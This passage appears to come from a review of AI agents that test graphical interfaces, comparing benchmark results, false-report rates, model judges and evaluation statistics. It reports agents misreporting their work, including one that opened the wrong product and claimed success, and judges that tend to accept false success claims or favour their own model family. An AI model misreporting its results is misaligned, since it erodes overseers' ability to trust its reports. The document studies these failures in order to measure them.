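Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code with its tools restricted to GUI actions and reporting. They also built a simple harness that gives a model its last three screenshots, its own notes and a list of the pages it has visited. Each agent had a budget of 300 actions and could file a report at any time, stating what was wrong and where.

| System | Defects reached | Defects reported (recall) |
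|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Simple harness, Opus 5.5 | 83.2% | 42.1% |
| Simple harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.1% | 27.4% |
| Simple harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.4% | 25.3% |
| Simple harness, GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.9% | 18.9% |
| Simple harness, Qwen3.7-Plus | 74.7% | 13.7% |
| Simple harness, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | 71.6% | 6.3% |

An agent reaches a defect when the element that triggers it appears on the screen. Even the weakest system reached most defects, so failure to explore explains little of the difference in recall. The DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and Doubao models ran with hidden reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their scores.

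The same model, Opus 5.5, found 30 percentage points more of the defects in Claude Code than in the simple harness. The published percentages correspond to these counts, out of 95 defects:

| Opus 5.5 in | Reached | Triggered | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 90 | 79 | 69 |
| Simple harness | About 80 | 65 | 40 |

Claude Code reported 87% of the defects it triggered, and the simple harness reported 62%. At 87%, the simple harness would have reported about 57 defects instead of 40, so better recognition accounts for more than half of Claude Code's gain in reported defects. The harness may not account for all of the gain, because Claude Code ran at medium reasoning effort while the simple harness used the provider's default setting.

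Other models gained much less. Claude Code raised GLM-5.3-Flash's recall by 4.3 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 3.2, and both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. A team can't assume that a harness built around one company's models will improve another's.

Wang and colleagues found that extra actions helped the weaker set-up more. Raising the budget from 300 to 500 actions increased recall by 10.5 points for Opus 5.5 in the simple harness and by 3.2 points for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Claude Code had already found 37.9% of the defects within its first 100 actions.

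### Defects that every agent missed

Some defects become visible only after the tester leaves the screen where it triggered them. In a copy of a cloud console, for example, the tester creates a storage bucket and the bucket list shows the right name, but the dashboard's activity log lists a different one. To catch the defect, the tester has to remember which bucket it created and compare that with the log.

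Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found four of the eight defects of this kind (50%), compared with 75% of the rest. No system in the simple harness found more than two. GLM-5.3-Flash found a larger share of these defects (25%) than of the others (18%), although Wang and colleagues describe them as the hardest for every agent. Eight defects are too few for precise rates, since finding four is consistent with a true rate from about 16% to 84%.

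The seven systems in the first table together missed 18 of the 95 defects. Claude Code alone found 69, and the six simple-harness systems together found 53, only eight of which Claude Code had missed. Running all seven systems instead of Claude Code alone would raise recall from 73% to 81%, but a team would have to read seven sets of reports.

The simple-harness runs show two ways an agent can miss a defect after reaching it. Sometimes the agent never performs the sequence of actions that triggers the defect. In one app, for example, the "Create" button turned grey as soon as anyone typed in the search box, but clicking "Create" on its own showed nothing wrong. None of the six systems reported defects of this type, and in 92% of the runs that reached one, the agent never triggered it.

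In other runs, the agent saw the symptom and explained it away. A converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, dropping the final I, and the agent noted that the converter worked normally. When a dialog failed to close after an item was created, the agent assumed that the design let users add several items in a row. Another agent clicked a contact called Alex John, which opened Taylor's conversation, and typed "Hello Taylor!" These agents had found the right screen and performed the right action, but had no firm expectation to compare the result with.

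### Variation between runs

Wang and colleagues ran two models four times each in the simple harness:

| | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | All four runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.8% | 27.4% | 21.1% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.9% | 31.6% | 24.7% | 45.3% |

DeepSeek led GLM by 8.5 points in the first run, but GLM led by 3.6 points on average. A single run therefore can't rank systems whose recall differs by only a few points.

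Repeating the test finds more bugs, with diminishing returns. The second run added 8 to 10 percentage points to the share of defects found, and the fourth added only 2 to 5. If each run had missed defects at random, four runs would have found about 61% of them for DeepSeek and 68% for GLM. The actual shares were lower, so the runs tended to miss the same defects.

Claude Code with Opus 5.5 ran only once, so its 95% interval of 64% to 80% accounts for the choice of apps in the benchmark but not for variation between runs. Its lead over every other system is large enough that neither a different set of apps nor another run would erase it, but its exact score might change.

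### Reach, trigger and detect in GUITestScape

Chen and colleagues collected 508 defects from the public issue trackers and bug reports of 61 Android apps. Many bugs appear only with particular data or settings, so the benchmark restores the same starting state before every run. It has 82 starting states and 384 navigation tasks, none of which mentions the defect. One task is to open the list of reasons for reporting a picture and then close it with the "X". The app should return to the picture but goes back to the home feed.

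The benchmark scores three stages separately:

- **Reach:** the agent gets to the state from which the defect can appear.
- **Trigger:** it performs the action that exposes the defect. A display defect needs no such action, so its trigger score equals its reach score.
- **Detect:** it recognises the defect and reports it.

The table gives first-attempt results for seven of the 13 systems:

| System | Reach recall | Trigger recall | Detect recall | Detect F1 |
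|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 88.5% | 57.0% | 69.4% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 94.9% | 86.4% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
| Opus 5.5 alone | 89.6% | 82.3% | 47.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 85.9% | 75.6% | 45.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.8% | 82.3% | 42.5% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone | 89.7% | 80.4% | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 68.1% | 54.9% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

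The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, detected 57.02% of the defects. Its F1 fell from 92.49% for triggering defects to 69.44% for detecting them. Recall shows the loss more directly. The agent failed to report about 36% of the defects it had triggered, and UI-TARS, a model trained to operate interfaces, failed to report 86%.

Claude Code's lead over Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is doubtful. Its published score is 57.02%, but weighting its scores for the five defect classes by the number of defects in each gives an average of about 54.5%, the same as Codex's score.

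Unexpected task results were especially difficult, and every system had a lower F1 on them than on navigation errors. In a finance app, for example, choosing Chinese changed the language button from "EN" to "ZH" but left the whole page in English, so a tester that checks only the button will conclude that the change worked.

Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the F1 of Claude Code with Opus 5.5 from 69.4% to 81.8%. For GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, another model trained to operate interfaces, the extra attempts raised F1 for triggering defects by 15.7 points but F1 for detecting them by only 0.6. The model exposed more defects but recognised almost none of the additional ones.

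A separate checking step helped much more. Chen and colleagues gave three agents two model-based verifiers, one for display defects and one for interaction defects. Recall rose from 7.5% to 57.0% for UI-TARS and from 40.6% to 71.0% for the general model Seed-1.8, which was then higher than any coding agent's recall on a first attempt. However, the model judge that scores the benchmark includes the same verifiers, so some of the gain may come from the tester and the judge making the same judgments, including wrong ones.

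### Why the two sets of figures cannot be merged

Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of the defects in one benchmark and 57.0% in the other. The difference does not show that Android apps are harder to test than web apps, because almost everything else differs too:

| | GUITAR-Bench | GUITestScape |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 20 web apps, half of them AI-generated | 61 Android apps |
| Defects | 95, written by a model from real patterns | 508, from bug reports |
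| Instruction | Look for defects anywhere | Carry out a task that leads to a defect |
| Correct report | Describes a seeded defect | Describes a defect visible in the run, judged by criteria for that app |

GUITestScape, like the smaller GUITestBench by Gao and colleagues, tests agents on routes that someone has already chosen as promising. Claude Code reported 64% of the defects it triggered in GUITestScape, compared with 87% in GUITAR-Bench, although a chosen route might be expected to make the task easier. Bugs taken from real reports may be subtler than seeded ones, or the judges may differ in strictness. Neither study tested these explanations.

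The effect of the harness also differs between the benchmarks. Claude Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by 30.5 points on GUITAR-Bench and 9.6 on GUITestScape. It lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's recall by 3.2 points on one benchmark and raised it by 16.5 on the other.

Precision differs most between GUITestScape and GUITAR-Bench. For Claude Code with Opus 5.5, it is about 89% in GUITestScape, as implied by the reported recall and F1, and 31% in GUITAR-Bench. Much of this gap probably comes from how the benchmarks count reports. GUITestScape scores what the agent reports on a set task, using criteria written for that app. GUITAR-Bench scores everything the agent reports while exploring the app freely, and counts a report as wrong if it doesn't match a seeded defect.

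### How many reports are false

Claude Code with Opus 5.5 filed 237 reports in GUITAR-Bench. Of these, 74 (31.2%) matched a seeded defect and 163 did not. To find out how many of the 163 were real bugs, Wang and colleagues sampled 20, replayed the agent's actions on the clean and defective builds, and read the source code. Eleven of the 20 were real bugs that were in the apps before the defects were seeded.

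If *m* is the share of reports that match a seeded defect and *v* is the share of unmatched reports that are real, then

valid reports = m + (1 − m) × v.

With *v* = 11/20, this gives 0.312 + 0.688 × 0.55 = 0.69, so about 69% of the reports were valid.

That estimate assumes that the unmatched reports divide evenly between the two groups of apps, because the audit took ten from each. Three of the ten from open-source apps were real, compared with eight of the ten from AI-generated copies. If all 163 unmatched reports came from open-source apps, 52% of all reports would be valid, compared with 86% if they all came from the copies. The paper does not give the actual split, which lies somewhere between these extremes.

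Sampling error widens the range further. With three real reports out of ten, the true share for open-source apps could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A team testing its own software can expect fewer than 69% of the agent's reports to be real bugs if its application has few bugs. The benchmark's apps had nearly five seeded defects each on average, so the agent had many real bugs to find. Without those defects, most reports would resemble the unmatched ones, of which about half were real overall and about a third in the open-source apps.

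The audit also shows that recall was measured on only some of the apps' bugs. At the audited rate, about 90 of the unmatched reports described real bugs, though some may have described the same one, so the apps contained many bugs besides the 95 seeded ones. The agent found 72.6% of the seeded bugs, but the share it found of all bugs is unknown.

Weaker systems filed far more false reports. In the three simple-harness systems that Wang and colleagues audited, only 5% to 20% of the sampled unmatched reports were real. The same correction, again assuming an even split, gives:

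| System | Reports matching a seeded defect | Unmatched reports found real | Estimated valid reports | Reports to read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 31.2% | 11 of 20 | 69% | 1.4 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.5% | 8 of 20 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Simple harness, GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.6% | 4 of 20 | 24% | 4.1 |
| Simple harness, Qwen3.7-Plus | 7.3% | 2 of 20 | 17% | 6.0 |
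| Simple harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0% | 1 of 20 | 15% | 6.9 |

Some false reports come from the tester's own mistakes. In GUITestScape, Opus 5.5 without Claude Code misclicked, opened the wrong post, and reported a navigation defect. It also reported a page that was still loading as a display defect. In the matching Claude Code runs, the same model retried the click or waited, and filed neither report.

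Testers that compare a new build with an old one still file false reports. *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) starts from a code change, writes test scenarios for it and runs them on the software before and after the change. A model then classifies each visible difference as intended or unintended. On 111 changes to four desktop applications, including Firefox and the game engine Godot, the tester filed 148 true reports and 171 false ones, a precision of 46%.

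Developers may dispute even a bug report that researchers have labelled "true". Su and colleagues sent the developers reports of 26 bugs that were still present in the latest versions. The developers fixed 16 and confirmed two more, but said that two others were intended behaviour. The remaining six were still under discussion.

### Ranking by recall or by precision

Wang and colleagues rank systems by recall because the seeded defects are the same for every agent and people have checked them, whereas precision against the list penalises an agent for finding real, unseeded bugs. They also argue that recall is more urgent while most systems miss most defects, and that precision should count for more once recall is much higher.

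The leading system, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, had higher recall and higher precision than the same model in the simple harness, and it filed fewer reports (237 against 383). It therefore did not get its higher recall by reporting everything that looked slightly odd, which an agent could do. It also ranks first by F1, with simple-harness Opus 5.5 second.

In other kinds of bug finding, however, systems that report more bugs do get higher recall. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents read the source code of 20 projects and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Recall correlated strongly with the number of findings (0.94), while precision stayed below 9% for every system. As in GUITAR-Bench, most unmatched findings were real bugs, and a panel of models judged about 85% of all findings valid.

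But a valid report is not always useful. Paina and colleagues estimated that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would go unfixed for at least ten years. The GUITAR-Bench audit checked whether reports were real, but not whether anyone would want to fix the bugs. The share of reports worth a developer's time may therefore be well below 69%.

Ranking by recall can also put two systems in the wrong order for a team that has to read the reports. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had slightly higher recall in the simple harness than in Claude Code (27.4% against 24.2%), but its reports were about three times as likely to be valid in Claude Code. The audit samples are small, but a gap between one real report in 20 and eight in 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

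At ten minutes per report, reading all 237 reports from Claude Code with Opus 5.5 would take about 40 hours, or two hours per app. Roughly a third of that time would go to false reports, compared with at least three-quarters for the simple-harness systems in the table. *LogicHunter* (2026), a study of automated testing for software libraries, states that industrial use usually requires precision above 90%, and none of the audited systems comes close to that.

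*LogicHunter* reached 91% precision by investigating each suspected bug in four independent sessions and reporting it only if all four agreed. A developer had to read 1.1 reports per real bug, compared with 3.4 to 8.1 when a model judged each failure without investigating it. Without the agreement rule, precision fell to 67% but recall rose from 71% to 86%. The sessions could read the library's source code and run test programs, which a tester that sees only the screen cannot do.

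As with scripted tests, the better choice depends on how much harm a missed bug does and who has to read the false reports. High recall is worth more if another step can discard false reports with little effort. Claude Code fixed nearly all the seeded defects it had found, but that experiment gives no evidence about how a repair agent would handle false reports, because it passed on only the reports that matched a seeded defect.

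## Checking the model that grades the tester

Two testers can describe the same defect in different words. If "Save" doesn't store the time zone, one may report that the old zone returns after a reload, and another that the page loses its settings. They may also reach the bug by different routes. Fixed rules can't cover every correct report and valid route, so both GUITAR-Bench and GUITestScape use a model judge to decide which reports count.

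Strict scoring rules can reject successful runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs by web agents. The tasks' official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the right park.

A model judge is more flexible, but its mistakes go straight into the published scores. Suppose that it credits a share s of the defects a tester has correctly reported and wrongly credits a share f of the rest. A tester with a true recall of r then gets

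measured recall = s × r + f × (1 − r).

With s at 95% and f at 5%, a true recall of 20% is measured as 23%, and a true recall of 70% is measured as 68%. Even a fairly good judge therefore shrinks the measured gap between weak and strong testers.

### How GUIJudge grades a run

Chen and colleagues built GUIJudge to score GUITestScape. It receives the tester's task, the full run, the tester's report and the written correctness criteria for that part of the app. It then works in four steps:

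1. It selects the criterion that applies to the task.
2. It searches the run for a screen that meets the criterion's precondition. If it finds one, the tester has reached the defect. It then searches forward for the interaction and its result, and keeps that part of the run.
3. It checks the retrieved part against the criterion. For a display defect, it examines each screen. For an interaction defect, it examines each action with the screens before and after it, along with the earlier steps.
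4. If it confirms a defect, it compares that defect with the tester's report and gives credit only if the two are consistent.

The prompt for interaction defects instructs the judge not to blame the application for a tester's wrong click, so a tester that clicks "Save as template" and reports "Save" as broken should get no credit. But the judge has to detect the misclick, and different models often mistake the same distractor for the intended widget.

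### GUIJudge against human labels

To check GUIJudge, two people with experience in Android testing labelled a set of real runs without seeing its answers. They agreed on 95% of the detection labels and settled the rest by discussion. In the table, recall is the share of the tester's correct detections that GUIJudge marked as correct.

| Judge | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GUIJudge | 97.12% | 93.95% |
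| GUIJudge with one check for both kinds of defect | 80.77% | 87.05% |
| GUIJudge without retrieval | 76.92% | 74.23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, asked directly | 67.31% | 67.53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly | 60.26% | 64.14% |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 53.85% | 61.88% |

GUIJudge runs on Claude Opus 4.6, and the procedure raised that model's recall from 60% to 97%. The gain was largest for layout defects, where recall rose from 15% to 96%.

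Retrieval mattered most when the evidence was spread over several screens. Without it, recall for unexpected task results fell from 92% to 65%, but recall for unresponsive controls fell only from 100% to 94%, because that fault is visible right after the click. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of judges on long computer-use runs, also found that selecting the relevant evidence and interpreting it both contribute to a good judgement.

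The percentages correspond to 202 runs. People credited the tester with a detection in 104 of them. GUIJudge did so in 101 of those 104 and in 10 of the other 98. Based on this sample, its true recall is probably between about 92% and 99%. It credited 111 detections in total, compared with 104 by people, so its errors favour the tester overall.

If those error rates held for Claude Code with Opus 5.5, its measured recall of 57.0% on GUITestScape would correspond to a true recall of about 54%. But the rates can't be the same for every tester. With f at 10%, a tester that found nothing would still score about 10%, but GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored only 1.2%. A tester that files few reports probably gives the judge few chances to credit one wrongly. A judge's error rates measured on one mix of testers are therefore a rough guide to its errors on another.

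GUIJudge also uses written criteria that a team may lack. Every known defect in GUITestScape has at least one matching criterion, which does not name the defect but describes the correct behaviour and where to check for it. The 97% applies to software with written criteria like these.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the criteria alone revealed the answer. They kept the task, the criteria and the tester's report but removed the part of the run that showed the defect. GUIJudge then credited no detections. This is reassuring, but the design nearly guarantees it, because the program can give credit only after retrieving a relevant part of the run. A harder control would keep the report that "Save" fails but replace the run with one through the same screens on a clean build, where "Save" works.

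When *AgentHorizon* withheld the task instruction instead of the evidence, Qwen 3.6 27B judged 98.9% of the runs successful. The paper warns against treating this control as a model of ordinary agent failures, but the result is a good reason to check that a judge's verdict changes when its inputs do.

GUIJudge's recall fell when another model replaced Claude, to 92% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Qwen 3.6 27B, which can run locally. Any two of the four models agreed on 91% to 96% of the runs. The procedure therefore does not depend on one company's model, although a smaller judge is likely to overlook more correct reports.

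### The same checks inside the tester

The two verifiers that Chen and colleagues added to three testers are GUIJudge's own defect checks. The testers kept their own navigation:

| Tester | Recall alone | Recall with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.48% | 57.02% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.42% | 61.27% |
| Seed-1.8 | 40.55% | 70.97% |

According to the paper, the written criteria did not tell the testers what to look for. During testing, the checks received the task, the current screen and the history of actions. The criteria were available only for scoring.

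The checks did give the testers other help. Their prompts list the types of defect with examples, such as text reading "undefined" or an icon out of line with its neighbours. The checks also make a model judge every step, which a tester may not do while navigating. If they ran on GUIJudge's default model, the small UI-TARS also had a much larger model as its inspector. UI-TARS improved the most, which fits that explanation, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the larger model from that of the prompts.

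People graded the assisted testers, so the gain does not come from the checks agreeing with a judge built from the same parts, a possibility raised in "Measuring bug reports from open-ended exploration". But GUIJudge graded the unassisted ones, so the two columns have different graders. One sign that they are not fully comparable is that UI-TARS triggered only 54.9% of the defects alone, yet was credited with detecting 57.0% with the checks. Either the new runs exposed more defects or the human graders were more generous, but neither would explain more than a small part of a 50-point gain.

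### Kappa and the audit of 60 decisions

GUITAR-Bench's judge has the narrower job of deciding whether a report describes a particular seeded defect. Wang and colleagues audited 60 of its decisions: 25 matches, 15 near misses, 10 random pairs that did not match, and 10 cases involving defects that appear only on a later screen. Two people judged each case independently and then agreed on an answer. The judge gave the same answer as they did in 58 cases (96.7%), with a kappa of 0.93.

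Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from two graders who answer independently at their usual rates, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the judge and the people each label half the pairs "match", they will agree on 50% of cases by chance, so an observed agreement of 96.7% gives κ = (0.967 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.93. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If 95 of 100 pairs do not match, a judge that always answers "no match" has 95% agreement but a kappa of 0.

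The two people agreed with each other less often than the judge agreed with their joint answer (93.3%, kappa 0.87). This does not mean the judge is better than a person, because each person's mistakes lowered their agreement with each other, but they removed those mistakes from the joint answer through discussion.

With two errors in 60, the judge's true error rate on such cases could be from about 1% to 11%. The sample was also chosen to include difficult cases, so its error rate isn't the rate for everyday reports. The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge tends to give too much credit or too little.

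This is enough to support the benchmark's main result but not its finer rankings. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69 of the 95 defects. If 11% of those matches were wrong, its recall would fall from 73% to about 65%, far above the next system's 42%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash are only two defects apart, so two wrong decisions could make them tie.

### Judges of other GUI runs

Most studies of judges for GUI runs test them on whether an agent completed a task, not on whether a bug report is right. These studies are still relevant to testing because accepting a failed task is much like passing a test that should fail. Their results are less encouraging than those of the two audits above.

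None of the 12 judges in *AgentRewardBench* had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one called successful had failed. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had chosen correctly, and the judge accepted this claim. Lù and colleagues point out that a judge without the screenshot can't catch such a mistake. In another run, the agent only put cereal in the cart, but the judge counted it as ordered. A tester's explanation of its own click is therefore poor evidence for a judge or for a person reviewing the run.

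Newer models do better. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone runs that people had labelled. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time, so the best judges matched the final labels about as often as the annotators matched each other. The choice of judge could still move an agent by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24 agents.

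None of the more elaborate methods was significantly more accurate, with any of the five models, than showing the model up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Including earlier screenshots along with the final one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. One common error was to rely too much on the last screen and miss something that had happened earlier. A judge making this error would overlook, for example, a "Settings saved" notice that had already faded.

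Models also err in opposite directions. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at the runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 errors were successes that the judges rejected, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that they accepted. Two judges with similar accuracy can therefore affect a test report quite differently. A team can choose its balance between precision and recall by combining methods. With GPT-5-mini, requiring approval from three of six methods gave 90% precision and 93% recall, and requiring five gave 95% and 67%.

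Judges seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 vision-language judges and found that they accepted failed runs whose agent claimed success far more often than they rejected real successes. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports better agreement for a judge of Windows tasks, with a kappa of 0.87 on 518 intermediate checkpoints and 0.83 on final results. That judge had many small, specific conditions to check, which may have made judging easier. Most of its errors came from windows covering the evidence.

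### Faults in the scoring code

Even when the judge is accurate, the score can be wrong because of errors in the ordinary code that collects the evidence and counts the results. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Junjie Chen, 2026) reports a case of this in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. These agents call software tools and change a database but do not read screenshots, so the results don't measure how GUI testers perform. However, a GUI benchmark that resets and compares application data could fail in the same way.

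To grade a run, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database, performs the reference solution, and compares the result with the data the agent left. It did not restore the agent's data afterwards. This did not affect the first score, but Chen's harness computed a second score after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the function compared that solution with itself. Correcting this lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

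Chen then tested whether a set of eight checks would catch such faults. Some checks use runs whose correct verdict is known, so a run that does nothing must fail and the reference solution must pass. Others require that scoring changes no data, and that scoring twice or in another order gives the same verdict. Chen put 21 faulty versions of the scoring function into three settings, two from τ-bench and one artificial. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the fault demonstrably changed the function's behaviour, and the checks caught 54 of these. The checks reported no faults in the repaired function.

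In all three misses, the scoring function hid an internal error, and the check meant to catch this recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. The checks also missed scoring that was too lenient with numbers. Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so 54 of 57 does not show how often the checks would catch unknown faults.

The known-answer checks are also easy to apply to bug reports. The grader should give a score of zero to a tester that files nothing, and it should match the written description of a seeded defect to that defect but not to a defect in another app.

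### One model family as builder, tester and judge

A team can now use one company's models to write an application, test it, fix it and approve the result. GUITAR-Bench comes close to this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the defects, and Claude Code with Opus 5.5 was the best tester. In a further experiment, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 also repaired what it had found.

It fixed 67 of the 69 defects it had detected, including all 33 display defects. The other two repairs addressed the reported problem but differed from the original app. One of them concerned an unresponsive "Reserve" button. After the repair, clicking it scrolled the page down to the room list, whereas in the original app it opened the checkout. Both designs are reasonable, and only the clean build showed which one was intended.

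The 97% repair rate excludes the 26 defects that the tester never detected. The loop found and fixed 71% of all 95 defects. Wang and colleagues also checked each repair against the clean build, a safeguard that real projects lack. Without that check, the model that chose the scrolling button might also have approved it.

A model that tests work from its own family may favour that work, or it may make the same mistakes. If one model builds a "Save" button on a wrong idea of what the button should do, a related model may test it against the same wrong idea and miss the fault, even if it doesn't favour its own family.

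The most direct evidence on favouritism in GUI runs comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues, who used two judges from the same model families as two of the agents. They measured whether each judge accepted its own family's failed runs unusually often, allowing for how other judges treated those runs. The Qwen judge accepted its own family's failures less often, by 8.8 percentage points. The GPT-5-mini judge accepted its family's failures more often, but only by 2.1 points, well within chance. *AgentRewardBench* also found no sign of favouritism. On one set of web tasks, a GPT-4o judge overrated GPT-4o's success rate by 8 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19, and so wrongly ranked Qwen above GPT-4o.

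Evidence from outside GUI testing is mixed:

- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the multimodal models it tested favoured their own outputs to some degree.
- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to text from their own families.
- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges, of which eight favoured themselves, nine did the reverse and three were close to neutral.
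- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text, and cites work suggesting that strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right.

None of these studies tests whether a model overlooks defects in an interface it built, or whether it too readily accepts bug reports from another model in its family, so both effects are inferences for now. GUITAR-Bench can't settle the first because no other model family wrote defects for comparison, and Opus 5.5 may lead simply because it is a stronger model.

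In GUITestScape, GUIJudge uses Claude Opus 4.6 by default. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 leads Codex with GPT-6 Astra by only 2.5 points, so a slight bias toward Claude models could determine their order. Chen and colleagues tried other judge models on the 202 labelled runs but did not publish the ranking under a different judge. Rescoring both systems' existing runs with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would show whether the lead depends on the judge.

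## Running an evaluation on a particular application and setting rules for use

Benchmark scores measure how a tester performed on other people's software, usually in a different harness. To decide how far to trust the tester with a particular application, a team has to measure its performance on that application.

### The procedure

The steps assume written tests for a web application. For a tester that explores on its own, count bug reports instead of verdicts.

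1. Fix the set-up and write it down: the model's exact version, the harness, the prompt, the window size, the waiting times, the limit on actions and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave every tester a window of 1,280 by 800 pixels and a fresh browser session. Record the retry rules too. Theirs set the temperature to 0 for most models but raised it, to as much as 0.7, after an empty reply.
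2. Sample the widgets. List the application's screens, draw about 100 at random and pick three widgets on each, so that the sample includes buttons, links, icons, text fields, menus and checkboxes. Keep a separate set of hard cases, such as lookalike neighbours and instructions for widgets that don't exist.
3. Score each click by box and by outcome, and log which element received it.
4. Run the tests on a clean build. A person checks every failing verdict, because the clean build may have bugs of its own. The remaining failures are false alarms.
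5. Run the tests on a build with seeded defects and count the misses. First confirm by hand that each defect is visible and that none hides another. Set some defects aside while adjusting the prompt, and use only those for the final count.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least three times without changing anything.
7. Have people audit a random sample of the reports and of the passes, with each click marked on its screenshot. Don't skip the passes, which people rarely review otherwise.
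8. Start again when the model, the harness or the interface changes. A provider may also update a model without announcing it. Demissie, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Fuzz*, kept their experiment short for this reason.

A sample that includes every type of widget may not reflect how often the tests click each type. Suppose that half the sampled widgets are icons, with an error rate of 10%, and the other half have an error rate of 1%. The error rate for the whole sample is 5.5%. If icons receive only a tenth of the clicks in the real tests, the expected error rate in those tests is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

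### What a given number of clicks can show

A tester that makes no errors in 300 clicks may still have an error rate of about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of making no errors in 300 independent clicks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 1% figure is the 3/n limit mentioned earlier, with n now the number of clicks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

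When there are some errors, the Wilson interval works well. If p is the observed rate and z is 1.96, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Six errors in 200 clicks give an error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(6, 200).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` computes this interval.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4% for the same data. If an evaluation finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true error rate were certain to be zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 items, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came much closer to 95%.

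| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 errors in 300 clicks | Up to about 1% |
| 6 errors in 200 clicks | 1.4–6.4% |
| 30 errors in 1,000 clicks | 2.1–4.3% |
| 16 of 20 seeded defects found | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 seeded defects found | 67–89% |

Defects take more work to prepare than clicks, so the interval for missed bugs is usually the widest in the report.

Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 3% error rate from a 6% one, a team needs about 750 clicks per model if it tests each model on different items. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, does this calculation.

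Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that testing both models on the same items usually helps, because models tend to find the same items hard. The comparison then depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose an old model makes ten errors in 200 clicks and its replacement makes six, with eight errors made only by the old model and four only by the new one. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 39% of the time, so the new model may be no better.

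### Clicks on the same screen

All of these intervals assume that clicks are independent. But clicks on the same screen share a layout, a visual style and confusing nearby widgets, so one crowded toolbar can cause several errors. Ten clicks on one screen therefore provide less information about the application than ten clicks spread across ten screens.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula

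design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of clicks per screen. The correlation ρ is 0 if clicks on one screen are no more alike than clicks on different screens, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together.

If the 200 clicks came from 20 screens, with ten clicks on each and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. The 200 clicks would then be equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and the interval around 3% would widen to 0.9–9.9%. Spreading the same 200 clicks over 100 screens, with two on each, would make them equivalent to about 167 independent clicks.

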